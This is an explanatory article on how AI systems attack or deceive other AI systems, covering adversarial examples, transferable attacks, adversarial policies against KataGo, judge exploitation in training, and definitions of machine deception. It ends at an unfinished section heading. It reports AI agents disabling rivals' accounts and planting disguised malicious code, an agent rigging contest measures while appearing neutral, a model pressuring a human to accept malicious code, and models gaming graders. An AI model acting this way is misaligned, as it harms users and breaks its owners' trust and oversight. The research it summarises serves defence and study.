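# How one AI system can manipulate or deceive another, and why trained models are exposed

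## What it means for one AI system to attack another

One AI system attacks another when it produces an input, a message or a piece of training material that makes the other behave in a way its owner would reject. The attacker may be a search program that alters a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it, or a chatbot that persuades another chatbot to break its rules. As early as January 2004, at a conference on spam at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed that a spam filter that learns from examples could work out which words to add to a spam message to get it past another filter of the same kind. Research on attacks against systems that learn, whether by people or machines, is called adversarial machine learning.

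### How models learn, and what agents are

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a trained model starts as a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the outputs improve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several ways of doing this, including supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers attached, and the procedure reduces a measure of the model's error. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more of it. Where no fixed rule can check an answer, developers often use a second model, called a judge, grader or reward model, to assign the reward.

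A model's learned behaviour is whatever it does because of the examples and rewards used to train it. Nobody wrote this behaviour down, so developers find out how a model handles an unusual input mostly by testing it.

A language model learns to continue text by predicting the next word in huge collections of writing. Its developers then train it further, on sample conversations and with rewards, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A company that builds a product on the model starts each conversation with a system prompt, which sets the model's role and limits. The model processes the system prompt, the user's message and any document it has opened as one run of text. It learns through training the tendency to obey the system prompt and the user but only read the document.

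An agent is a model whose output can trigger actions through tools, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending a message. When several agents work together, much of what each one reads is text the others wrote.

### What an attacker may know

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to an input makes the answer most wrong. In a black-box attack, it can only send inputs and look at the answers. In a gray-box attack, it has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer uses. White-box attacks are mainly useful for showing the worst case.

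When the target is an agent, the attacker's access matters as much as its knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: an outsider who can only leave material where the agent will come across it, a user with legitimate but limited access, and a supplier who can tamper with the model or its tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds the attacker's place in the network, which determines which agents it can influence directly and which it can influence only through others.

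These scales suit human attackers, but they leave out the advantage an AI attacker may have if it runs on the same model as its target. Copies of one model tend to act alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an account of experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. An attacker that shares its target's model could presumably rehearse on itself, and would then know much more than a black-box attacker does without having seen the weights.

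### Three tests

An incident belongs to the subject if it passes three tests:

1. Authorship: an AI system finds, writes or adapts the attack.
2. Mechanism: the attack works through the target's learned behaviour, and not through an ordinary software bug.
3. Aim: the attack serves an aim that the target's owner would reject.

Graham-Cumming's experiment passes all of them. One filter found the words, the words worked because of what the other filter had learned about spam, and they let through the spam that people install a filter to block.

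Under the authorship test, the attack must come from an AI system, so a person who types a trick into a chatbot doesn't count. The target must also be an AI system. This excludes the most publicised part of a 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which an Anthropic model under test pressed the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

Vassilev and colleagues draw much the same line as the mechanism test. They cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. For example, someone who guesses an administrator's password and switches a model off has attacked the computer running the model, rather than the model itself. The distinction matters in practice because a programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, whereas the learning algorithms in wide use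 lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on. Developers adopt many defences simply because they appear to work.

In the aim test, an aim can be either a person's purpose or the outcome that an attacking system's task or reward pushes it towards, whether or not any person wants that outcome. An owner who consents to a test of their system has not consented to what the test brings about. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to search for weaknesses in a reward model whose weights they had frozen, while another, the Auditor, learned to detect the responses that exploited them. The researchers asked for this attack, but they would still reject a chatbot that had learned to give such responses. Red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent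 to find its weaknesses, therefore meets the aim test.

### Four effects on the target

The mildest-looking effect is error, where the target keeps doing its task but gets the answer wrong. An image classifier does this when it is given an adversarial example, a picture altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model mislabel it. A game-playing model can fail similarly against an opponent that makes strange moves its training didn't cover.

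In persuasion, the attacker uses a message or a conversation to give the target reasons, a false report or a made-up setting. The target then produces something it was trained to refuse, which is called a jailbreak, or acts on something untrue. Hijacking, also called prompt injection, requires no argument. The attacker places instructions in material the target will read, such as a web page or an email, and the target follows them as if its user had given them.

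Teaching happens earlier, during the target's training. The attacker gets material into the training data, and the target learns a behaviour from it along with everything else. Sometimes that behaviour is a backdoor, which stays hidden until a chosen signal appears.

A single message can contain both an argument and an instruction, so persuasion and hijacking are often hard to distinguish. Teaching is easier to identify because the taught behaviour stays in the target's weights after the attacker has gone, whereas a target misled by an altered picture or a hostile web page behaves as before once that input is removed. An agent with long-term memory complicates this distinction, since it can store an instruction and act on it much later. The type of harm is a separate question from the method of attack. Vassilev and colleagues sort harms by whether the attack stops a system from working, makes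 it work wrongly or gets private information out of it, and a hijacked agent could suffer any of these.

### Whether one machine can deceive another

In the everyday sense, deceiving someone means making them believe something you know is false. This definition may not apply between two AI systems, because it is unclear whether the attacker knows anything or whether the target believes anything.

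Most writers have focused on the attacker because they have human victims in mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The deceiver need not literally have beliefs or goals, as long as its behavior follows a pattern too regular to be accidental. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, extend the idea to victims that are AI systems. On their account, a sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief and acts reasonably on it, and the sender stands to gain. Hallucination does not count, because the model gains nothing by making things up. Their definition does not require intentions, but it still relies on the sender having beliefs, since one condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's own.

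*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a stricter definition, which defines belief and intention by behaviour alone. Its example is a war game in which one player is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. The other player does best to attack only when it sees a retreat. An honest player would defend when strong and retreat when weak. A bluffer defends even when weak, so the opponent doesn't attack. If the bluffer would play honestly against an opponent that never attacks, then its reason for bluffing was to influence the opponent's decision, and it intended to prevent the attack.

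Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show why that question is hard to settle for real models. Borrowing from research on animals, they separate passive deception (a stick insect's shape), conditioned deception (a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden) and tactical deception, where the deceiver acts because of what the other party will come to think. In one of their examples, the party misled is another AI system. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it decided on them. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality. The summaries came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed it. This could be a plan to conceal information or a habit that training rewarded. Smith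 and colleagues lean towards habit because the task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could tell.

One approach is to attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. This works for people and animals because their goals are fairly clear. But a language model's goals are uncertain, and what it appears to believe changes with the wording of the prompt.

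Anthropic tested the target's side of deception in a setting where lost accuracy can stand in for belief. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. Because the reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted what the other scouts said. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. The liar was a script, so the test measured gullibility rather than an attack by an AI system.

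On a definition that combines these approaches, one system deceives another if its output changes the target's decisions as if something false were true, and if that effect explains why the attacker produces that output. The explanation may lie in what the attacker is doing at the time, as with the bluffer, or in its training, as is probably the case with the loan summaries.

### Cases at the edge

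Suppose a person hides an instruction in a web page, an agent reads the page and passes the text on unchanged, and a second agent obeys it. This case passes the mechanism and aim tests but fails the authorship test, because a person wrote the attack and the first agent only relayed it. If the first agent rewords the instruction to suit the second, it has adapted the attack, and the case passes all three tests. Injections that make each agent pass them on are borderline cases. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, traces them back to work by Lee and Tiwari in 2024. A pure relay is a human attack, but it still deserves attention because an agent may well trust a message from an agent it works with more than a stranger's web page.

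A generative adversarial network is a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture, half real and half generated, and estimates the probability that each image is real. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) writes this estimate as D(G(z)) for a generated image. Training pushes the discriminator to lower D(G(z)) towards 0 and the generator to raise it towards 1. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which proposed the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Smith and colleagues use the generator as an example of passive deception, since it has no other way of behaving. The generator meets the authorship and mechanism tests but not the aim test, because whoever owns the discriminator wants it fooled, since the product is a generator that can fool it.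 A similar generator used against somebody else's malware detector would also meet the aim test.

A harder case is a model that learns during training to exploit the grader that scores it, even though nobody is attacking anybody. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as its only reward, and tried seven judges in all. One judge had a measured accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems. The model adopted a pattern of this kind in 12 of the 36 main runs. The researchers counted a pattern as adopted if the share of test answers that fitted it, were wrong and still got past the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two consecutive checks.

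That 12 in 36 is no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. Left to itself, the small model hardly ever produced such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted 14 patterns in its fine-tuning data beforehand. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation. The experiment is more useful for explaining which loophole a model finds. Training can strengthen a pattern only if the model happens to produce it and the judge happens to accept it. With 256 responses in each training step, the expected number of rewarded ones is

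exposure = 256 × p × FPR

where p is the share of responses that show the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. For the judge that liked the opening brace, this means the brace had to make up about 1.2% of the model's responses before training had enough to work with. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure at the start. It was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six.

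The difficulty of the problems also mattered. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and weights each by how it did against the rest. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). An answer that uses the trick therefore gets a weight of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.54 if it is one of six. On easy problems, where honest answers mostly succeed, the trick gets little weight, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation.

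Two frequencies, both measured before training began, were enough to identify the loophole. These results can therefore be explained without assuming that the model began to treat its evaluator as something to manipulate, which is how *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploitation of graders. Smith and colleagues likewise expect that a model that learns to convince its grader is mostly showing a reflex. A model far larger than this one might do something cleverer.

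Whether this case counts as an attack depends on what counts as an aim, and opinions could reasonably differ on that. The researchers supplied the patterns, but the model's training found which one earned reward, and that pattern worked through the judge's learned grading habits. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise without an adversary, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* lists misalignment that emerges by itself among the threats. If an aim can be the outcome a reward pushes towards, the case is an attack, since no developer wants a model that answers mathematics problems with punctuation. That definition seems better, because the judge fails in the same way no matter who or what came up with the string.

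In the last case the agents did real damage to one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a machine each and told them to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, each in a different new programming language. None knew at the start about the others. Over four hours the agents came to treat the others' interference as deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. Anderson worries that harsher reinforcement learning will push agents so hard to finish a task that small mistakes in their instructions set off conflicts like this. The Mythos 5 result is somewhat reassuring, though in some of those runs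 one agent locked the others out before making peace.

The sabotage meets the authorship condition, since nobody told the agents to sabotage anything. It also meets the aim condition if each agent is treated as working for a user who wants the job done. Most of it fails the mechanism condition, because locking an account or stopping a process works just as well against a program that has never learned anything. Even a plainly deceptive plan can fail this condition. One Opus 4.6 agent meant to have its server identify itself as the rival's version so that the rival's watchdog would leave it running, but the watchdog was a script rather than a trained model. The disguised code would meet the condition wherever another agent read it and blamed the wrong party.

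Several runs with Mythos 5 contain a clearer and much more polite example, in which one agent's persuasion passes all three tests. The agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest to see which version performed best. In its written reasoning, the agent working in Rust, a language likely to win on speed, considered which measures would favour Rust but still look neutral enough for the others to accept. It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and dropped the jobs their users had given them.

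## Attacks that search for a target's mistakes

An attacker can search for a target's mistakes without knowing in advance where they are. It tries inputs, measures how wrong the target's answers are, and continues in whichever direction makes them worse. The search adjusts pixels if the target is an image classifier, and trains an opponent if the target plays a game.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

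The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the loss. If θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), while |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

The bound ε keeps the change small. Digital pictures usually store each colour value of each pixel as one of 256 levels, so researchers write the bound as a fraction of 255. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, which is usually hard to see.

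Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every input value by the full ε in that direction. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, much like a single training step. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changing each input value by the smallest step an 8-bit image can store was enough to change the label.

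Later attacks take many small steps instead of one and trim the result back inside the bound after each step, a procedure called projected gradient descent. Researchers now mostly compare models using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked for themselves that one classifier got 46.5% of 1,000 pictures right under a hundred steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.2% under AutoAttack. Any accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack could lower.

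### Why small changes have large effects

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and weights with an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by 0.02. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, each change adds an average of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the score, for a total of 1.0. If the attacker raises or lowers each input at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A classifier that gave the right label by a margin of 0.5 would switch to the wrong one under the first attack, but a typical random change would be far too small to switch it.

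The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, but the random shift grows only in proportion to √n, so larger inputs favour the attacker. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the weights are of similar size, an aligned change to the image is about 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their main evidence was that such a crude method worked so well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the deeper network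 on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped. It still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the type of noise. This is expected from the linear case, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

They also tried a very non-linear model, a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. But such networks are also poor at recognising anything that differs much from their stored patterns.

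*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear assumption and rejects it. Many networks are made up of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation requires a picture and its attacked version to lie on the same piece. In practice they lie on different pieces, and a network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack still works, so small effects can evidently add up across many pieces, but being "too linear" can't be the whole reason it works.

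The linear account also leaves open why training should produce weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models pick up patterns which really do predict the label but which a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and E for the average over the data, a feature is

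useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model will rely on a fragile feature, such as a faint texture that people can't see, as readily as on a robust one, such as a pair of ears.

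They tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. Then they relabelled the picture with that wrong class, so an obvious dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these pictures and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original set. The new model could hardly have learned to recognise normal pictures from alterations that merely exploited a quirk of the first model.

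A small part of that 63.3% may come from slight changes the alterations made to features that people can also see. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving every picture of a given class the same wrong label. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, so relying on them would have lowered the score. The new model still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

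Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples have another cause. They call these examples bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Following earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran, they made examples that fooled one model but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. A new model trained on these examples learned nothing from them, scoring 11.3% and 7.8%. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or shift in colour, 85.7% of them went back to their original label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one.

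Bugs matter mostly when the attacker can make only very small changes. When changes were limited to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary model had little effect on the other copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. So fragile features explain most, but not all, of the attacks that researchers usually study. This account is compatible with the linear one, since many small changes can add up to a fragile feature.

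### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An adversarial example built for one model often fools another, even if the second has a different design and learned from different data. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can therefore calculate an attack using full knowledge of a model it owns, then use it on a model it knows nothing about.

Both explanations attribute transfer largely to models learning similar things when they learn the same task. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when their deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models share fragile features because those features are in the data. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and attacks built for the original model worked most often on the designs that learned most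 from those pictures. This is what their theory predicted, though five designs is a small sample.

Recent evidence on transfer is mixed. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes attacks meant to make guard models, which screen pictures for unsafe content, block harmless ones. Altered pictures succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard model they were built for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others, which had different vision encoders (the parts that turn a picture into numbers). In the paper's scenario, the attacker is a rival company with its own guard model and would benefit from this low transfer.

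The attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), by contrast, transferred to commercial models whose weights are secret, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. One attack altered an AI-generated portrait of a woman so that its numerical representation matched that of a man. Claude was shown the original and altered portraits side by side, and it described two different people, citing their apparent genders.

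The difference probably comes from how the attackers built the pictures. The ones that transferred had to work at once on several public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. That should favour features that many models share over flaws found in only one. If so, low transfer from a single model is weak evidence that a target is safe.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The obvious defence is to include the attack in the training. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the weights that

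minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the bound

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier. At each training step, a program finds a damaging change to the current examples, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Because the weights keep changing, the program has to keep finding new attacks, so this kind of training takes a lot of computation.

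Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that gave equal weight to clean and attacked digits, and it cut their network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, where the problem is harder, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary model classified 94.1% of normal pictures correctly, but only 0.7% of pictures attacked at 8/255. Adversarial training changed these figures to 87.8% and 61.6%. But the method protects only against roughly the attacks used in training, and when they doubled the bound to 16/255, the second model's accuracy fell to 14.2%.

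Ilyas and colleagues had hoped that much of the protection could come from the data alone. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses, and ordinary training on these pictures gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their model got 42.2% of pictures right at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. It had apparently still found fragile features in pictures meant to exclude them.

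*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of normal pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the best accuracy under attack is about 64%, even with a bound half as large. Robust ImageNet models also lose an average of 8.5 percentage points on normal pictures compared with ordinary models of the same design. A company that rarely expects an attack may well decide that the robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

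Making a model bigger does not replace a defence. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on three sizes of an image model, with 21, 86 and 300 million weights, that had to find pictures of the same building. Without a defence, a standard measure of how well the model ranked the matching pictures fell below 1.6% at every size.

Developers have tried many other defences, and specialists have broken many of them by designing an attack around each one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this on its own. The agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of real-world defences, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real-world ones. These figures are from March 2025, and the rates would probably be considerably higher now because language models have improved so much.

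Even a model that withstands small changes to its input can make strange mistakes on other inputs. Reznik and colleagues took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, which keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They used an evolutionary algorithm that, in each round, proposed 22 settings for a picture-generating program, measured how strongly each classifier favoured its assigned label, and shifted its next proposals towards the best settings. This black-box search used the classifiers' probabilities but no gradients.

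Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each of the 1,008 resulting pictures. On pictures made to set one classifier against another, the four classifiers matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about half, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person picks, but the design didn't guarantee that none of the four would do clearly better than the rest. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

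### Opponents that win without playing well

An attacker can alter a picture file but can rarely alter what another system's sensors record without tampering with the scene, as in tests with altered road signs. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether an attacker could do similar damage just by acting in the same environment as its target. For example, a pedestrian can't edit single pixels in a self-driving car's camera, but can choose where to walk.

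A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, in this case a neural network. An adversarial policy has learned to make a particular opponent fail, without being good in general. Gleave and colleagues looked for such policies in simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The targets had trained by self-play, or playing against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

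If the target no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The game then becomes an ordinary one-player reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker acts, the frozen target responds, and the attacker earns a reward at the end if it wins. The attacker observed how the target acted but had no access to its weights. The attacker trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, completing 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the target's training used.

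As a blocker, the attacker won 86% of its games, whereas a normal blocker won 47%. The attacker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the attacker caused this by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the attacker 99% of the time. The same change hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the attacker had been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

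In this game, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strangeness alone was not enough to confuse a robot that had only seen normal opponents. In a penalty shoot-out, though, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so strangeness may explain part of the attacker's success there.

The attack also had limits. In a sumo game where the first robot to fall loses, the attacker couldn't lie down, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attacker did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the target then observes only 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24, which would fit the idea that targets with larger inputs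 are easier to attack. Four-legged robots may also just be harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against normal blockers. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then ran the attack again on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first. The new attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is closer to blocking than the first attacker's method.

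### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad play

These robots weren't especially skilled, and greater skill might have removed the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of them by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches a set number of possible continuations before each move. It learned by self-play, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to exploit.

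The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Wang and colleagues trained them from scratch in games against a frozen KataGo, with two additions to the method used on the robots:

- When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that learns by self-play assumes instead that its opponent plays as it does.
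- The attacker began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. Otherwise it would have lost nearly every game and learned little.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a few lines of ordinary code to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

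Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the normal version when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

In the second attack, known as the cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses the whole group. A human player would notice the danger much sooner.

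More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million continuations per move. Searching that many takes KataGo over an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player would normally win none. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still predicted these programs' moves as if they were KataGo.

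People were much better at transferring the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Humans carried out these attacks, but an AI system found the method. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before, though people had used KataGo heavily for years.

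### Three defences against the cyclic attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program, even when that program examined 4,096 continuations per move. It still won by capturing rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later stage of this defence and two others.

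The original defence had by then grown to a few tenths of a percent of training games, with more positions that people had set up by hand. Tseng and colleagues ran the second defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third defence, they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge the safety of a group too locally to cope with a large ring.

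Each defended program then faced attackers trained specifically against it. Most of these started from an earlier attacker rather than from scratch.

| Defence | New attacker | Continuations examined per move by the target | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
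| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This was the only attack in the table that didn't depend on a ring, and it became less effective when KataGo searched further.

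The nine rounds gave the most protection. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 continuations, where KataGo is already superhuman, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did much better at high levels of search, but it had used 26% as much computing power as the target. The defence therefore made attacks require more computing power and stopped some of them altogether.

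The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. At 512 continuations, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never played against a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its habits and so may never learn what it consistently misjudges. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

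To human players, the rings in the different attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle the rings they had trained on but failed on slightly different ones. They seem to have learned particular patterns rather than the general fact that a ring of stones can be captured.

Tseng and colleagues still think a robust Go program may be possible. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks would let a program train on many more. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone is attacking it. The newest network they tested is from May 2024, and a current one might do better.

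Results from other games since then are not encouraging. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to attackers that are neither allies nor opponents of the target, in settings with several parties, including the video game StarCraft II. Retraining the target against three fixed attackers did not protect it well. A more elaborate defence worked with one attacker and one target, but failed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers trained again.

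New attackers also have to suit the defence they face. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 versions of one learned attacker, each with different training settings, and tested them all on six defended agents. The strongest 5% of attackers against each agent had little overlap with the strongest 5% against the others. An agent may therefore withstand the attackers that worked best on an earlier agent and still lose badly to others from the same set.

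## Language models that talk other models into breaking their rules

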